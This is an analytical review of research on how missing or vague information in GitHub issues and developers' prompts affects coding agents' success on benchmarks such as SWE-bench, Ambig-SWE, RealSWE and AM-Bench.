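The text is probably right. Of five examples printed in the appendix, four lack the desired behavior and three lack error information. Five examples are weak evidence, but older evidence supports the same conclusion. Almost every report that Chaparro and colleagues read described the failure, and most did not state the desired behavior. However, the 112 issues differ from ordinary bug reports because annotators had selected them as badly unclear, and they include feature requests. One of the five examples is a request for Django to accept placeholders in the names of database constraints. The annotator noted that the issue mentioned no error, and the researchers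 recorded error information as missing, although a feature request has no error to report. If many of the 112 issues are like this, a 65% rate of missing error information would be less surprising.

The contradiction matters most for the paper's argument that the most common gaps are not the ones that most affect an agent's success. In the experiments, missing error information had the largest effect. If the desired behavior is the most common gap, a model that asks about whatever is usually missing will waste many of its questions. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the one with the largest effect, so that model's choice of questions needs much less correction. The ranking by effect does not depend on these frequencies, because it comes from issues from which the researchers had removed information themselves.

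Either way, the percentages refer only to issues that were already badly unclear. If the 112 issues are typical of the 38.3% that OpenAI flagged, a harmful omission of the desired behavior affects about a quarter of all SWE-bench issues by the text's figure, or about an eighth by the table's. Both are far below the 65% of bug reports in which Chaparro and colleagues found no explicit statement of the desired behavior. The two projects drew on different trackers, but the gap is probably mostly because Chaparro and colleagues recorded every omission, whereas the annotators explained only the ones that bothered them.

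The same caution applies to the 3% for version or environment. Annotators seldom complained about a missing version number, but that doesn't mean 97% of issues included one. Anyone working on a SWE-bench task already has the repository as it was before the fix, so the version rarely matters. A maintainer trying to reproduce a crash that happened on someone else's computer may need it badly.

### Why people leave things out

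Often the reporter doesn't have the information. Reporters told Zimmermann and colleagues that they frequently had no way of telling which component a bug was in. A stack trace may exist on the reporter's computer, but in a log file that only experienced users know about. In *What Makes a Satisficing Bug Report?*, Dal Sasso, Mocci and colleagues (2016) put similar questions to 22 people, most of them experienced programmers, from the community around the Pharo programming environment. They rated stack traces among the easiest things to provide, although reporters from Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla had found them difficult. They had the most trouble writing a test case and naming the class or file at fault. The survey is tiny, but it makes sense that experienced programmers can find a stack trace and still not know where the bug is.

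A reporter also sees the bug on only one computer, so they cannot know whether it occurs on other people's systems. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much information this leaves out by looking at duplicates, which are separate reports of the same bug. When they merged the Eclipse duplicates with the original reports, the average number of operating systems per bug rose from 1 to 1.63, and the number of stack traces nearly tripled.

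In other cases the reporter has seen the failure but cannot make it happen again. One developer in the survey contrasted people who point to the exact lines to fix with people who describe strange behavior that is hard to reproduce. Someone whose editor froze once, after an afternoon of work, can't list the steps that led to it without a lot of investigation. A test case takes even more effort, because the reporter has to reduce the problem to something a stranger can run.

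People also leave out what seems obvious. Hardly anyone who reports a crash adds that the program should not crash. The Eclipse report that developers rated highest got full marks from all three of its raters. In it, the reporter gives an example program and tells the reader to double-click an item and notice that it does not expand, then to disable one piece of code and notice that it does. The reporter never says outright that the item should expand in both cases, but the steps make that clear. However, what is obvious to the reporter may be a matter of opinion to someone else. In another of the 112 issues, the author wrote that deleting a Django record while keeping its parents failed to preserve all the parents' relationships. The annotator couldn't tell which relationships the author meant, or how many levels of ancestors the fix should cover.

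What counts as obvious depends on who will read the issue. Developers often open issues for bugs they intend to fix themselves, and then a reminder is enough. Karim and colleagues left out such reports. They also dropped the whole Ambari project because most of its reports were of this kind and they expected the descriptions to be incomplete. SWE-bench's selection rules don't exclude reports that developers write for themselves. Regular contributors can also write less because of their reputation. According to one developer in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey, a vague report from a well-known reporter still gets more attention than one from a stranger, and developers spend longer trying to reproduce the bug.

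Some reports link to important information instead of including it. Firefox and other Mozilla programs sent the stack traces from crashes to a separate database, and reporters often pasted a link instead of the trace. One of the 112 issues, from Astropy, relies on a link to a Stack Overflow question, and the annotator found it hard to work out from the issue alone how the problem arose or what should happen instead. A maintainer would have followed the link, but an agent that receives only the issue's text and has no internet access can't get the linked information.

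What a report omits depends on what the reporter knows and on the kind of bug. End users of Mozilla's programs can take a screenshot but can rarely supply a code example. People who report bugs in Apache's Java libraries are mostly developers, who run into the bugs while writing code and can paste that code into the report. Reports without steps to reproduce are more likely than others to concern bugs that nobody can trigger at will. If a researcher deletes the steps from a report of an easily reproduced bug, the result may look much like a report that never had them, but an agent can still run the program and watch it fail. The person who filed the original report also knows the steps and could supply them if asked, whereas many people who leave them out have nothing to add.

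## Degraded tasks set beside real issues and real prompts

A recipe for deleting details from a task doesn't account for why people leave things out of requests, but the resulting texts might still resemble real requests. Two teams have compared the two kinds of text directly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with SWE-bench issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, and Kim and colleagues compared benchmark problems with prompts that developers had typed to coding agents.

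### Summaries and underspecified issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a method from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues' *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023). First, a language model reads samples from two sets of texts and proposes statements that might be true of one set more often than the other, such as "contains a link". Then a model checks each statement against the texts, and the program keeps the statements that pass. This second stage is needed because a model that has seen ten texts from each set will readily propose differences that are due to chance. In an earlier version of the method, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 proposed differences by completing the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and a second model tested them on a larger sample.

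The natural issues more often contained concrete technical details (code, error messages, references to files and lines), information for reproducing the problem, links, and conversational fragments such as unfinished sentences than the summaries did. No feature was significantly more common in the summaries.

That last result depends partly on wording. "Describes a fault without naming the function" would surely be true of more summaries than issues, but it only restates that the summaries lack detail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also list the four differences without giving their size, so error messages could be twice or ten times as common in the natural issues.

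Their examples show the contrast more clearly. In django-13952, the issue's author reports that Django's `migrate` command, which updates a database, prints messages that a test can't capture. The command passes its verbosity setting to two functions, both named in the issue, but not where to send their output. The author includes the command that triggers the problem, says where the output should go, and links to the discussion where the problem came up. A Django developer could probably start work at once. The issue doesn't specify design details of the fix, such as what to call a new argument, and hidden tests can depend on them.

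The issue sympy-11794 is at the other extreme. It has a title, "ASCII printing for Singularity Function", and one sentence repeating that somebody needs to implement this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite it as evidence that some natural issues are as vague as their summaries. It is as short as the summaries, but it names the feature, so an agent can search SymPy for singularity functions and look at how the library prints other functions in plain text. It doesn't specify the desired output. The Astropy summary had nearly the opposite gap, because it left out `Header.fromstring`.

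A third example, sphinx-7234, is chatty. Its author thinks "it would be nice" if Sphinx, a documentation generator, could "automagically" find all the variants of a certain kind of Python function and list them together. The request is imprecise, but the author names the exact Python feature, `@functools.singledispatch`.

Three hand-picked issues can't show how common each type is, but all three issue writers name the part of the software they mean, while the summaries typically drop nearly all the names. Some real issues, such as sympy-11794, are also bare, but bare descriptions are the norm among the summaries.

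The two sets also started from different material. The summaries come from the screened issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the natural issues are ones that annotators had rejected as unclear. Kim and colleagues classify 86% of the Verified tasks as bug fixes, but two of the three natural examples above are feature requests, which have no stack trace to omit. This mismatch strengthens the main finding, because the summaries had clearer originals and still ended up with less code and fewer error messages than the natural issues. However, the comparison can't show what a Verified issue would have looked like if its author had written it carelessly.

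### Whether links and style matter to an agent

Vijayvargiya and colleagues reply that two of the four differences, links and conversational style, may not affect agents directly, because the agents can't access external information. For their own experiments this is mostly right. They had disabled web browsing, so a link led nowhere. (The address may still have been of some use. The one in django-13952 includes the number of a public pull request, which a model could have seen in training.)

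Agents in daily use don't browse the web very often, but they can usually open a link in a prompt. In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues counted 6,979 web searches and page fetches, or about one for every 33 prompts. Another 10.5% of the agents' tool calls ran either `git` or `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which can read issues and pull requests.

A short reference can even lead an agent to the whole answer. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from prompts that developers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. Some prompts mentioned a code change by its number, as in "address the CI failure on diff D123", and the researchers had to discard them because the agents could use the number to fetch the finished solution from Meta's internal systems. A summarizer that cuts such a reference as clutter removes the most valuable part of the request.

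The point about style has better support. When Kim and colleagues reworded complete requests in a casual tone, the change had no consistent effect on agents' success. But they also aimed for confident commands, so their experiment provides little evidence about unfinished thoughts. If a reporter writes that the cause might be in the cache, though they haven't really looked, the programmer can use the hedge to judge how far to trust the diagnosis. A tidy summary may include the diagnosis without the hedge.

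The reply doesn't cover the other two differences, which are probably the important ones. An agent can search the code for the text of an error message and run a code example to reproduce the failure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries remove this material more aggressively than real authors do.

### Where the SWE-chat prompts come from

The SWE-chat dataset is the main public source for what developers type to coding agents. Its logs come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session's prompts, responses and commands on a separate branch of the repository and links them to the resulting commits. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with these logs, download the logs where the license allows, and remove personal data and passwords. They don't collect images, so when a developer sent a screenshot with a prompt,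 the dataset lacks information that the agent had.

The September 2026 release covers 589 users and 707 repositories. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and none come from private company code. Because the logs are saved with commits, the dataset tends to miss sessions whose results the developer completely abandoned. If vague requests lead to abandoned work more often than clear ones, vague requests are underrepresented.

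Kim and colleagues used an early snapshot of 5,851 sessions, slightly fewer than the 6,000-plus in the first published description. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which used nearly the same data, reports sessions from 198 repositories, logged between January and April 2026. With so few repositories, the habits of a handful of busy developers can shift the percentages.

They kept only the first request of each session, since SWE-bench agents also get a single request. Of these, they selected the 1,589 that a language model had labeled as creating new code or debugging. When they read them, they found that more than half were not written by the user. An agent had written 542, nearly all of them plans produced in the "plan mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then passed on as the opening message of a session. Other tools had generated or wrapped 273. They removed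 all of these, along with 56 that were either personal templates of unclear origin or contained only a link to an issue or a short command. That left 718 prompts.

Filtering out agent-written requests makes sense for studying how people write, but it discards many of the detailed requests that agents receive. A developer who spends twenty minutes working out a plan with an agent and then starts a new session with that plan has made a thorough request, even if a model typed it. If all 542 agent-written requests were detailed, adding them back would lower the share of sparse requests from 88% to about 50%.

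### What the prompts contain

Kim and colleagues took their categories, which they call fields, from GitHub's default issue templates. A bug-fix request can contain a problem statement (what is going wrong), the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the bug, information about the environment, and additional information (such as links and dates). For a feature request, the fields are a problem statement (the feature the person wants), the motivation, and additional information. GPT-5.4 labeled the 718 prompts and the 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

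Nearly every prompt and benchmark problem has a problem statement, but the two groups differ in what else they include. Among bug fixes, 5.4% of prompts include the desired behavior, compared with 73.5% of benchmark problems. Steps to reproduce appear in 8.9% of prompts and 66.9% of benchmark problems, and environment information in 3.3% and 25.9%. Among feature requests, 8.9% of prompts give a motivation, compared with 96.1% of benchmark problems. Overall, 64% of prompts contain only a problem statement and another 24% add only miscellaneous information. Together, these make up 88% of prompts, compared with 7% of benchmark problems.

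The tone differs almost as much. GPT-5.4 classified 87% of the prompts as casual and about half as commands, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal and 89% were plain statements.

These figures don't mean that 88% of prompts are underspecified. As Kim and colleagues point out, the problem statement in a feature request already describes the desired behavior. Feature requests make up about 40% of the prompts. One of their constructed examples, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command," contains only a problem statement, but a Django developer would know what to build. A one-line report of a crash can be just as clear.

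The 7% also does not describe ordinary GitHub issues, because more than half of the benchmark problems are rewritten requests from SWE-bench Pro, with the added requirements merged into the text, and the rest come from the screened Verified set. Ordinary bug reports are a fairer comparison. Chaparro and colleagues found that 35% of them state the desired behavior and 51% give steps to reproduce. The prompts also fall well below these levels, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the prompts and the benchmarks.

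The labeling rules may widen the gap further. Under Kim and colleagues' published instructions, the model must put each line of text in exactly one field. An issue has many lines, but a prompt may have only one, so "the total shows 9 but it should be 10" would count as a problem statement with no desired behavior. Human reviewers found 93% of the labels on the SWE-chat prompts fully appropriate, so the rule can't explain a difference of almost 70 points, but it could easily affect a figure as low as 5.4%.

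Many developers who write a sparse first message apparently still know quite well what they want. Baumann and colleagues had a model sort users into types by their behavior over a whole session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise technical corrections. The labels are rough, as the model agreed with human annotators on only 69 of 100 sessions.

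### What an average length conceals

The 718 prompts average 1,427 characters, or roughly 240 words of ordinary English, which is surprisingly long for texts that mostly contain a single kind of information. Problems in the four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured average between 1,672 and 2,776 characters, so the average "short" prompt is only 15% shorter than the average problem in the benchmark with the shortest problems.

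The definition of the problem statement helps explain this, because it includes any output or error messages. A prompt with one typed line followed by 200 lines of log therefore counts as only a problem statement. A few such prompts can also greatly raise the mean. Nine prompts of 300 characters and one of 11,600 average 1,430 characters, although none of them is close to that length.

Other sources suggest that people usually type much less. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the maker of a popular AI code editor, gives a median task length of 390 characters for its internal benchmark, CursorBench, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. The company took these tasks from its own engineers' sessions and favored difficult work, so the median may not hold for its customers. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), an analysis of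 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming editors, the first message averages 30.7 words, or about 180 characters, an eighth of the SWE-chat average.

Some of this variation comes from what each study counts. The JetBrains sessions include questions about how code works, but Kim and colleagues filtered such questions out. An editor can also attach a file or a selected passage, so the developer has less to paste. The JetBrains analysis concludes that no single pattern of use is the true one and that a benchmark should match the setting it is meant for.

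The project itself can supply context too. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a single software project whose developer had written extensive background documents for the agent. Over 80% of the project's 2,801 prompts had 100 words or fewer. The documents may have saved the developer from explaining things in prompts, but there were no sessions without them for comparison, and most of the prompts were follow-ups, which tend to be short anyway.

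The length of a typed request can be a poor guide to how much information the agent has, as one CursorBench task shows. An engineer reports that the second and third attempts at a scoring job succeeded, but that an error message still appeared at the end saying all three had failed. The request is a few lines of lower-case text asking the agent to check for a bug and fix it. It also points to 35 lines of a source file and a set of production logs. The cause was a fault in a tool that translates the code before it runs, and the logs contained unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. The agent has far more evidence here than in most GitHub issues, and its difficulty is working out which parts matter.

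As evidence that their benchmark is realistic, Kim and colleagues note that its requests average 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 average for real prompts. But two sets of texts can have similar averages for different reasons. Pasted material probably accounts for much of the length of the real prompts, while the length of the constructed ones depends on what the person reporting the issue wrote under "describe the bug".

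### Evidence without a wish

Another CursorBench task consists of a pasted stack trace and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article promoting one of the company's models. The developer doesn't describe the problem in words, state the desired behavior or give any steps. But the trace shows which function failed, where, and through which chain of calls, and an agent can reasonably assume that the developer wants the error to go away.

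A typical Ambig-SWE summary, by contrast, gives the gist of the problem in a well-formed sentence and omits the evidence. For example, "A method fails with Python 3 byte input" identifies the kind of fault, but not which of the library's thousands of methods has it. Both texts are short, and Kim and colleagues' scheme would count both as a problem statement alone. But an agent given the trace has to work out what the developer wants, while one given the summary has to find the code the developer means.

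The table compares the three kinds of text. The first column describes summaries like those in Ambig-SWE, and the last two describe tendencies with many exceptions.

| | Degraded task (summary) | Underspecified issue | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the affected part | Usually lost | Usually kept | Often given, or replaced by a pointer to a file |
| Code and error messages | Mostly lost | Often kept | Often pasted or attached, occasionally the whole request |
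| Steps to reproduce | Mostly lost | Kept more often than in summaries | Rare (9% of bug-fix prompts) |
| Desired behavior | Sometimes survives in outline | Often missing or open to interpretation | Rarely explicit for bugs (5%); for features, it is the request itself |
| Links and references | Lost | Often kept, but of little use to an agent without web access | Files, logs and earlier changes, which the agent can usually open |
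| Style | Tidy and impersonal | A report, sometimes with asides and unfinished thoughts | Casual, about half of them commands |
| Mistaken claims | Only those already in the original | Possible | Possible |

The last row matters because people are sometimes wrong about their own software, and shortening an accurate issue won't introduce that kind of mistake. In a third CursorBench task, the developer blames the wrong module, and part of the test is whether the model challenges the claim or accepts it and gets stuck.

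Other ways of degrading a task produce text closer to real issues and prompts than summaries do. The variants in *Asking What Matters* each lose one to three kinds of information, so code and error messages survive unless they are drawn for removal. These variants should therefore resemble underspecified issues like django-13952 much better. The constructed requests from Kim and colleagues keep error messages as part of the problem statement and follow the mix of fields in the SWE-chat prompts.

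Even the reworded requests still show traces of the issues they came from. One published example asks the agent to fix a chart tool in the plotting library Matplotlib and ends with "attn @ericpre", a note to a particular maintainer that nobody would type to an agent. Another links to a Django ticket and a mailing-list thread, and says the matter "came up while reading a PR". Human reviewers confirmed that the rewording made requests more casual and more like commands, but they compared the new versions with the originals, not with real prompts. It is still unknown whether a developer could tell the constructed requests from real ones.

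The way prompts refer to things may be the hardest feature to reproduce by deletion. Jha and colleagues read all 132 prompts in their Meta benchmark and found that developers used internal names without explaining them, cited earlier changes by number and gave full paths to files. Some prompts asked the agent to copy a pattern. In one, the developer wanted a new type added everywhere that a certain existing type appeared, and suggested using two other types as examples to find all the places. The request doesn't specify the result and doesn't need to, because the examples in the code do. To turn a GitHub issue into a prompt like this, a researcher would have to find a suitable example in the repository and replace the description with a reference to it.

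## Experiments that remove information and measure the loss

In several large experiments, researchers have run agents on complete and degraded versions of the same tasks, and scores fell in every experiment. The loss is usually between about a seventh and nearly half of the original score, but in one extreme case the score fell to zero. The kind of missing information that does the most harm also seems to vary between experiments. Both differences depend heavily on what the researchers removed, which agents they ran and how they graded the results.

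### Issues cut down to a summary

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran six models on Ambig-SWE, a set of 500 issues that GPT-4o had summarized so heavily that few names remained. Each model received the complete issue in the full setting and only the summary in the hidden setting. In the interactive setting, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user before starting on the code.

Every model did best in the full setting and worst in the hidden one. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved about 62% of the tasks in the interactive setting. That was 89% of its rate in the full setting, which must therefore have been about 69%. Asking questions raised no model's rate by more than 74% over the hidden setting, so Sonnet 4 must have resolved at least 35% of the tasks from the summary alone. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, resolved about 50% of the tasks with complete issues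 and at least 23% with summaries. Two other models from 2024, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, resolved only about 12% and 9% with complete issues, so their rates could not fall far when information was removed.

A third is a surprisingly good result for Sonnet 4, since the researchers had asked GPT-4o for summaries that no agent could solve. Sonnet 4 compensated for the missing details by searching the code at length and trying several solutions. This cost so much that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues in the hidden setting.

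Only agents in the full setting saw the developers' comments, so the gap between the full and hidden settings also includes the effect of losing those comments. Maintainers sometimes use them to settle details that the hidden tests check. An agent given the original issue without comments would therefore probably have scored somewhat lower than one in the full setting, and replacing the issue with the summary would have reduced its score by less than the measured gap.

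Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 70.4% of the tasks with the complete issues and 54.8% with the underspecified ones when no questions were asked, a drop of 15.6 points, or 22%. With a second agent that looked for gaps and asked questions, the model resolved 69.4% of the underspecified tasks.

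### Requests cut to match real prompts

Kim and colleagues built their requests from parts of benchmark problems instead of summarizing the problems. GPT-5.4 sorted each sentence of a problem into one of the researchers' fields, then reworded the text as a casual, confident command, leaving code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers could produce any combination of information for the same task by choosing which fields to include.

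The benchmark uses one variant of each of its 381 tasks. In 278 tasks, the agent gets only the problem statement, and in the other 103 it also gets information such as links and dates. These proportions are based on the sparse prompts in SWE-chat, which make up 88% of the prompts that Kim and colleagues analyzed. The other 12% contained more information, such as the desired behavior. The benchmark includes no prompts of this kind, so its prompts are slightly sparser overall than those in SWE-chat.

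Kim and colleagues did not want to invent any fields, so they looked for tasks whose original text contained all of them. Only 302 of the 1,229 problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers took from the container (the prepared copy of the software and its surroundings) in which the agent would work. They then dropped 22 tasks in quality checks, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. These tasks are harder than the ones left out, since DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of them in their original form and 63.0% of the others.

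Seven models attempted each task three times in both forms, using a simple agent program that can only run shell commands and stops after 100 steps. The table gives their average resolution rates, ordered by original score.

| Model | Original text | RealSWE text | Loss in points | Share of score lost | Loss on bug fixes | Loss on feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 | 15% | 10.4 | 5.5 |
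| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 | 13% | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 | 16% | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 | 10% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 | 16% | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 | 13% | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 | 12% | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or 13.6% of the original score. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on feature requests. Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss is larger for bug fixes because a precise description of the intended behavior may be critical to them, whereas feature requests already contain one.

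The agents took only 1.8% more steps on the sparse requests. They seem to have worked much as before, unlike Sonnet 4, which searched the code at length. Perhaps they didn't detect that anything was missing, or perhaps nothing they could find would have helped.

None of the seven models tested was a frontier model. Kim and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 among the stronger systems they did not test. There is no sign in the table that stronger models lose less, though they might be expected to because they can work out more for themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best original score, lost a larger share of its score than MiniMax M3, which had the worst.

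### A loss of 46% and a loss of 14%

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed chosen categories of information from SWE-bench Verified issues and ran one model on 700 variants, each missing one to three categories. The model resolved 43.8% of the complete issues and 23.7% of the variants. The loss of 20.1 points is 46% of the original score, more than three times the average share lost in RealSWE.

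The two experiments differ in several ways besides the use of artificial deletion, and any of these could produce a gap of this kind. The threefold gap is therefore not enough to conclude that artificial deletion exaggerates the harm of unclear requests by that factor, or that RealSWE corrects for this.

The model was Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters, whereas two of the seven models in RealSWE have about a trillion. It also had a tight limit of 30 steps. In RealSWE, the models averaged between 43 and 82 steps per task even with the original text. The two agent programs divide work into steps differently, but in Ambig-SWE Claude Sonnet 4 used the same program as Seed OSS and averaged 65 steps on the summaries. An agent that needs ten extra steps to find a function the issue no longer names would have plenty of steps left for the repair under a limit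 of 100, but might not under a limit of 30. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from runs that hit the limit before the agent had finished.

The benchmarks also differ in their mix of tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, while half of RealSWE's tasks are feature requests, where scores drop less when information is removed. On RealSWE's bug fixes alone, models lost about 17% of their original score, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 46% loss on SWE-bench Verified.

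Another difference is that the variants of the Verified issues could lose the description of the failure, but every RealSWE request keeps its problem statement. The amount of text removed explains little of the difference in performance loss, since most RealSWE requests lack all the other fields and still reduce the agents' performance less than the Verified variants do.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the agent accounts for much of the gap. Summaries like those in Ambig-SWE remove more information than deleting one to three categories does, yet this model lost only 22% of its score. A weaker model with a short step limit lost twice that share on requests that kept more information. This isn't a controlled comparison either, because the texts differed as well as the models. Measuring how much realism contributes would require running the same agent, with the same step limit,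 on both kinds of variant. Both projects draw on SWE-bench Verified, so the variants could be based on the same issues.

### Which missing information costs the most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig ranked their six categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount the winnings rise when that member joins, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

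Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent resolves 20% of tasks when it has neither the error message nor the desired behavior, 40% with the error message alone, 30% with the desired behavior alone and 60% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The desired behavior adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40 points, the whole gain from 20% to 60%. Averaging is useful because how much a piece of information helps can depend on what other information the agent has.

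Six categories can be added in 720 different orders, and the researchers couldn't test every combination on every issue, so they trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present in a variant and calculated the values from its predictions. Error information had the highest average value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, version and environment details, and the desired behavior at 0.057. External references scored 0.036.

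These numbers are averages of absolute values, not points lost, so a category scores high if its presence strongly changes the prediction in either direction, even toward failure. The ranking is also uncertain. When the researchers recalculated it from 10,000 random resamples of their data, the categories' ranges overlapped, and they treat the order only as an indicative trend. Unlike the fall from 43.8% to 23.7%, which is a paired comparison, the ranking pools variants of different issues. Issues that contain an error message to remove may differ in other ways from issues that never had one.

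Kim and colleagues measured the value of each field more directly by starting with requests that contained every field and removing one field at a time. They ran four of their models at each stage. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, then the environment details and then the steps to reproduce lowered performance by 1.8 points in total, and none of these removals caused a statistically significant drop. Removing the desired behavior as well, which left only the problem statement, lowered performance by another 8.0 points, and all four models lost between 7 and 9 points. Stating the desired behavior also helped when it was combined with other sets of fields, although the benefit was less certain in some of them.

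Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for much of this drop, losing 7.1 points, and the other three models' losses were too small to distinguish from chance.

In one experiment, error information ranks first and the desired behavior fairly low, while in the other, the desired behavior is nearly all that matters. These results mostly don't conflict, because RealSWE never removes the problem statement, which describes the observed failure and includes any error messages. It therefore overlaps with the top category in the other ranking. RealSWE measures how much each remaining field adds when the agent already knows what went wrong. An agent could need the description of the failure most and still benefit from being told the desired behavior.

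RealSWE's construction probably exaggerates the effect of removing the desired behavior. At least 45% of its tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, since 45% are in languages other than Python and SWE-bench Verified contains only Python. The text of SWE-bench Pro tasks includes requirements that annotators wrote with the hidden tests in view, and in a bug report, much of that list presumably counts as desired behavior. Removing the desired behavior therefore removes some guidance about the tests that no ordinary user would have supplied, so a real user's sentence describing the desired behavior is probably worth less than 8 points.

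The environment details have the opposite problem. In between 79 and 101 of the 192 bug fixes, the researchers copied these details from the agent's own container, where the agent could have found them with a command or two. It is therefore unsurprising that deleting them made no difference. Deleting them could matter when a developer's program fails only on a particular phone, which the agent could not identify from its container.

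The result for reproduction steps may likewise not hold for reports that naturally lack them. Every bug in the set came with steps, so somebody had managed to trigger it.

Which experiment is more relevant depends on the requests an agent will receive. The GitHub issues that annotators flagged as badly unclear sometimes don't explain the failure. Developers' prompts nearly always include some problem statement but seldom the desired behavior, a pattern closer to what RealSWE tests. However, a problem statement can be as vague as "saving is broken again". RealSWE keeps the whole description from a thorough issue, including any pasted stack trace, so it may understate how much agents lose when a developer's description is vague.

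### Wording and the difficulty of the task

Changing the style of a request while keeping its information had little effect on scores in RealSWE. On bug fixes, the four models' scores changed by −1.6 to +0.9 points, with an average change of zero. On feature requests, the average score fell by 1.8 points. None of the changes was statistically significant.

A much larger study found similar evidence without altering any requests. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyzed 45,769 tasks that one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted almost five times each on average. Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of each task, covering the reference solution, the repository and the wording of the request, and trained models to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed.

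Prediction accuracy is measured as AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. All the features together reached 0.863. The solution alone reached 0.846 and the repository alone 0.839, but the wording alone reached only 0.599. Adding the wording to the solution and the repository improved the AUC by just 0.002. Agents failed more often when the fix was scattered over many places or the repository was large.

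Wording mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty than for the hardest ones. At least one wording feature was among the five largest influences on the prediction in 70% of tasks with about an average predicted chance of success, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. A confusing sentence may determine the outcome when the agent could either succeed or fail, but it makes little difference when the task is far beyond the agent.

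These results don't show that missing information is harmless. The wording features include the number of sentences, pronouns per sentence and chains of words joined by "and". A request can score well on all of them and still omit what the software should do. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that their features capture conditions in which ambiguity can arise, and that context often makes the meaning clear anyway. The study is also observational, so it can't establish what would have happened if the same issue had contained more or less information. It does show how much tasks differ for reasons unrelated to the text, which is a good argument for paired comparisons.

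### Missing goals and missing restrictions

The experiments on SWE-bench tasks measure success only by whether the hidden tests pass. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately. Completion means that the agent did the job in the complete request, and compliance means that it broke none of that request's rules. A run succeeds only if it achieves both. The researchers combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination three times on every version of the 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs.

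| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was unclear or absent, agents seldom finished the intended job but mostly kept to the rules. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with complete requests but almost always broke a rule they hadn't seen. Context covers the inputs and surroundings, such as which of several data sources is the official one. Without clear context, agents finished fewer jobs and used much more text while searching. Runs with ambiguous context averaged 181,000 tokens (the word fragments that models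 process), compared with 107,000 for complete requests. Each run had to end within five minutes, so, as with the 30-step limit, some runs may have failed because the extra searching used up the time.

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three domains. This makes sense, because an agent that sees two possible goals will sometimes pick the right one.

The losses are far greater than in the experiments on SWE-bench tasks, and they are weak evidence of how often everyday requests fail. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent agents from recovering the missing information, and they gave each task tools that offer other goals, other data sources or access to forbidden material. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the goal was usually counted as a failure. The researchers estimate that if those agents had received full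 answers, the success rate on tasks with missing goals would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

If every model lost the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. The ranking hardly changed in RealSWE. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, passing DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and the other models kept their relative order.

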